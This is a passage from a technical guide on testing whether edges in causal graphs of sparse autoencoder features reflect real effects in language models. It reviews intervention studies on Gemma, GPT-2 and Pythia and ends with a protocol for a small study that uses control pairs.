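| The 150 features where proposed edges start | 150 | 30,000 |

A graph learned from recordings cuts the number of passes by a factor of 1,500 compared with testing pairs one at a time, but by a factor of only six compared with using one pass per upstream feature. At 100 passes a second, testing every upstream feature would take half an hour, so a small study needs the graph mainly to find out whether the method that produced it works. The graph saves many more passes when there are many features. With 32,768 features in each of 12 layers, testing every upstream feature on 200 prompts would take about 72 million passes.

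### What interventions showed about features picked by association

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped SAE features by association and then intervened on the groups. They ran Gemma 2 2B on prompts such as one that states the capitals of three countries and then asks for China's. In each layer, they kept any feature that was among the five most active at some token. They connected two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens correlated above 0.9. They then removed features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text and treated each connected group as a unit.

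A correlation threshold of 0.9 is less strict than it sounds, because two sparse features easily exceed it if they fire on the same single token of the prompt. When Deng and colleagues ablated the groups, most had little effect on the output, and typically only two or three had a large effect. They used correlation to find the candidate groups, then selected among them partly by hand, with help from the interventions.

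The selected groups had specific effects. After ablation of the China group, the model's most likely answer for the capital of China changed from Beijing, at 97%, to Madrid, at 39%. Deng and colleagues also ablated one group while amplifying another, for example to make the model answer a question about China as if it concerned Nigeria. They changed the concept (such as the country), the relation (such as capital or currency), or both. The table shows how often the model gave the intended wrong answer:

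| Task | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation of 11 words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transformations of 8 verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |
| Country facts, using only the most influential feature of each group | 83% | 83% | 75% |

These rates are somewhat too high because Deng and colleagues chose the amplification strength that worked best on the same prompts, but chance can't explain them, since a random disturbance would rarely turn "Beijing" into "Abuja". The researchers also replaced the network's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, which discards the reconstruction error, so some of the change after ablation may come from the missing error. The experiments show that co-active features can be causally important as a group, but they don't test the edges inside a group, where a correlation of 0.9 between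 features in neighbouring layers could just mean that the features are near-copies.

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026), an independent researcher's study of GPT-2 small, found weaker effects for single features picked by association. The task was again IOI, in which the correct answer is one of two names in the sentence. Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 features on 2,000 IOI prompts and looked for features that respond to a name when it is the correct answer. Their average activations ranged from 30 to 52 when the name was correct and from 0 to 7 when it was the other name in the sentence.

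The measure of success was the logit difference, the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the wrong one. The baseline difference was 3.77. Ablating one of the ten most selective features lowered it by an average of 0.67 on prompts with that feature's name and barely changed it on other prompts. The features are therefore causal, but each accounts for less than a fifth of the model's preference on average.

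Ablating fifteen selective features together lowered the average logit difference from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still got 98.4% of prompts right. Munigety concludes that the network has redundant pathways. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each feature matters only for its own name. The ten most selective features belong to ten different names out of the 16 in the prompts. If each lowers the logit difference by about 0.65 on a sixteenth of the prompts, ablating all ten should lower the average by 0.41, which is close to the measured drop of 0.39. Ablating several features that respond to the same name would be a better test of redundancy.

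Munigety also reports that more selective features have smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56. With only ten features, this correlation is not significant even at the 0.05 level (Fisher z test, z = −1.67). Still, ranking features by selectivity can mislead. The feature for "Sid" was the most selective of the ten, but its ablation effect of 0.34 was among the smallest.

### Starting from interventions

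Marks and colleagues use interventions to find features in the first place. They approximate every feature's effect on one output measure, keep those above a threshold, and then compute the edges between them. For an edge from an upstream feature u to a downstream feature d, they change u, hold all nodes in between at their original values, and calculate how the resulting change in d affects the output. The gradient version multiplies two slopes:

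edge weight ≈ (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u_patch − u_clean)

The slope ∂d/∂u holds the nodes in between constant, so together with the change in u it gives the direct effect that a DAG edge represents. The slope ∂m/∂d makes the weight also depend on whether d matters for the chosen output, so a strong influence on a feature that plays no part in the task gets a weight near zero. Edge weights from this method and edges from PC can differ without either being wrong.

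On subject–verb agreement, about 100 nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's performance and about 500 explained most of Gemma 2 2B's, on prompts that Marks and colleagues had not used to find the circuits. Explaining half took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. The nodes include SAE error terms, which somewhat biases the comparison against neurons. The evaluation also left out the first third of each circuit, because early features respond to particular words that did not recur in the test prompts. The circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted node by node were smaller. For agreement across a relative clause, they had 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, and each explained only about 21% of performance.

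A replication by David Udell and collaborators, posted on LessWrong, was more discouraging. They applied the gradient method to GPT-2 small on five ordinary prompts, such as "Make America Great", and checked whether the strongest features and edges explained the next word. The top feature promoted the model's most likely next word in only two of the five cases. In those two cases, the features with the strongest edges into the top feature either had no clear meaning or responded to casual exclamations. They conclude that linking ordinary SAEs, each trained on one point in the network, cannot provide complete explanations. Five prompts is a small sample, and the conclusion depends on whether people could interpret the features. An edge can describe a real influence even if nobody can interpret the two features it connects, so the replication is stronger evidence against the graphs as explanations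 than against the individual edges.

### When an intervention gives the wrong answer

Editing a feature can put the network in a state that no real prompt produces. The later layers then receive inputs unlike those in training, so their response may be poor evidence of how the network normally works. Guo and colleagues found that nearly all of a typical edit lies outside the directions in which recorded activations vary. Deng and colleagues' results suggest that this can matter even with small changes to individual features. They amplified each feature by a fraction of the highest activation they had observed for it. Edits meant to change the country succeeded 96% of the time at a fraction of 0.1, 54% at 0.2, and 17% at 0.3. A feature that was initially off would still be well within its own range at 0.3, so the failures probably came from changing many features together.

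Researchers can reduce this problem by patching in values from real prompts and by repeating the test with an edit half as large. If the effect disappears or reverses, the result depends on the size of the edit. Zero is a common value for an SAE feature, so setting a single feature to zero is usually a mild change. But a direct-effect test can't entirely avoid unusual combinations of feature values, because it holds fixed some features that would normally respond to A. Researchers can check how much of the effect is general disturbance by measuring how the same edit changes unrelated features.

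Backup components cause the opposite error by hiding a real influence. Suppose B = max(A, A′) and both upstream features are at 2. Ablating A leaves B at 2, although A alone would activate it. Raising A to 3 reveals the influence because B rises to 3. Another kind of backup becomes active only when A is missing. If the table contains the backup feature, a direct-effect test can hold it at its original value so that it can't compensate, and can then find an influence that ordinary ablation misses. Backups outside the table can still compensate. A researcher should therefore try switching A on as well as off, and report a null result as "no effect detected".

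An effect may also hold only for the prompts used to measure it. Munigety changed the sentence frame from "When … went to the …" to "After … arrived at the …, it was … who handed …". The features fired almost as strongly as before, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. (Munigety gives 0.89 as the baseline for this comparison but reports 0.67 for the main experiment.) The effect for "Sid" fell from 0.85 to 0.08. Attention heads were more robust. Patching the most important head restored slightly more than the full logit difference in the original frame and 96% of it in the new one.

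The remedy is to intervene on prompts that were not used to choose the features, preferably with different wording. Deng and colleagues found their groups using prompts that contain solved examples but tested the groups on direct questions, which makes their success on country facts more convincing. If only one kind of prompt is available, the claim should cover only that kind.

### A protocol for a small study

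For example, a study might use 300 independent prompts and 60 SAE features, ten in each of six layers. Recording and editing every feature at the last token keeps the test simple, because an edit there can affect only later layers at the same position.

1. Split the prompts into two halves of 150. If they come from templates, put each template entirely in one half. Write down the independence test, its significance level and the rule for confirming an edge before looking at the second half.
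2. On the first half, choose the features and run PC-stable with the layer order. Choose features that fire on at least 10% of prompts, so that each has at least 15 active samples.
3. For each proposed edge A → B, draw a random feature B′ from B's layer that has a similar firing rate and no edge from A. The pair A and B′ serves as the control.
4. On each prompt in the second half, run the network with A at zero and with A at its median active value from the first half. Hold the other recorded features at their original values. Record B and B′ before thresholding, because a thresholded feature may be zero in both runs.
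5. Subtract the value with A off from the value with A on, and divide by the downstream feature's standard deviation. Count a pair as confirmed if the average difference is at least 0.2 in size and has the same sign on at least three-quarters of the prompts.
6. Report the share of confirmed pairs among the proposed edges and among the controls.

The control pairs follow the same logic as in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), where patching a proposed set of attention heads counts as evidence only if it has a larger effect than patching the same number of random heads at the same positions. Because both pairs use the same A, a disruptive edit raises both rates, and the same passes measure B and B′, which saves computation.

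The threshold in step 5 is a convention, but the study needs one because almost any edit to a network slightly changes almost every later value. Testing whether the effect differs from zero would therefore confirm nearly every proposed edge. Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello (2025), in *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce*, demonstrate a related problem in randomised trials whose outcomes are SAE features. They simulated a treatment that affects one feature strongly and the others a hundredth as much. As the sample grew, significance tests flagged all the features, even with a Bonferroni correction.

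Suppose PC proposes 40 edges, and the interventions confirm 24 of them (60%) and 6 of the 40 controls (15%). The difference is 45 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 26 to 64 if we treat the pairs as independent. Edges that share a feature are not independent, so the true interval is wider. With only ten edges and ten controls, confirming 6 edges and 2 controls could easily happen by chance (p = 0.17 by Fisher's exact test).

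The control rate also indicates how many direct effects the graph misses. The 60 features form 1,500 pairs in different layers, and 1,460 of these pairs have no edge. If 15% of the pairs without an edge have a direct effect, PC missed about 220 direct effects and found 24.

A second set of controls would test whether conditioning helped, using pairs that were correlated in round 0 but lost their edge in a later round. If the interventions confirm these pairs as often as the proposed edges, a list of the strongest correlations would have been as good a shortlist as the graph.

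If the 40 edges start at 25 features, the interventions take 7,500 passes, plus 150 unedited ones. Editing all 50 features in the first five layers would take 15,000. At this size, a researcher can test every pair and count PC's false and missed edges directly.
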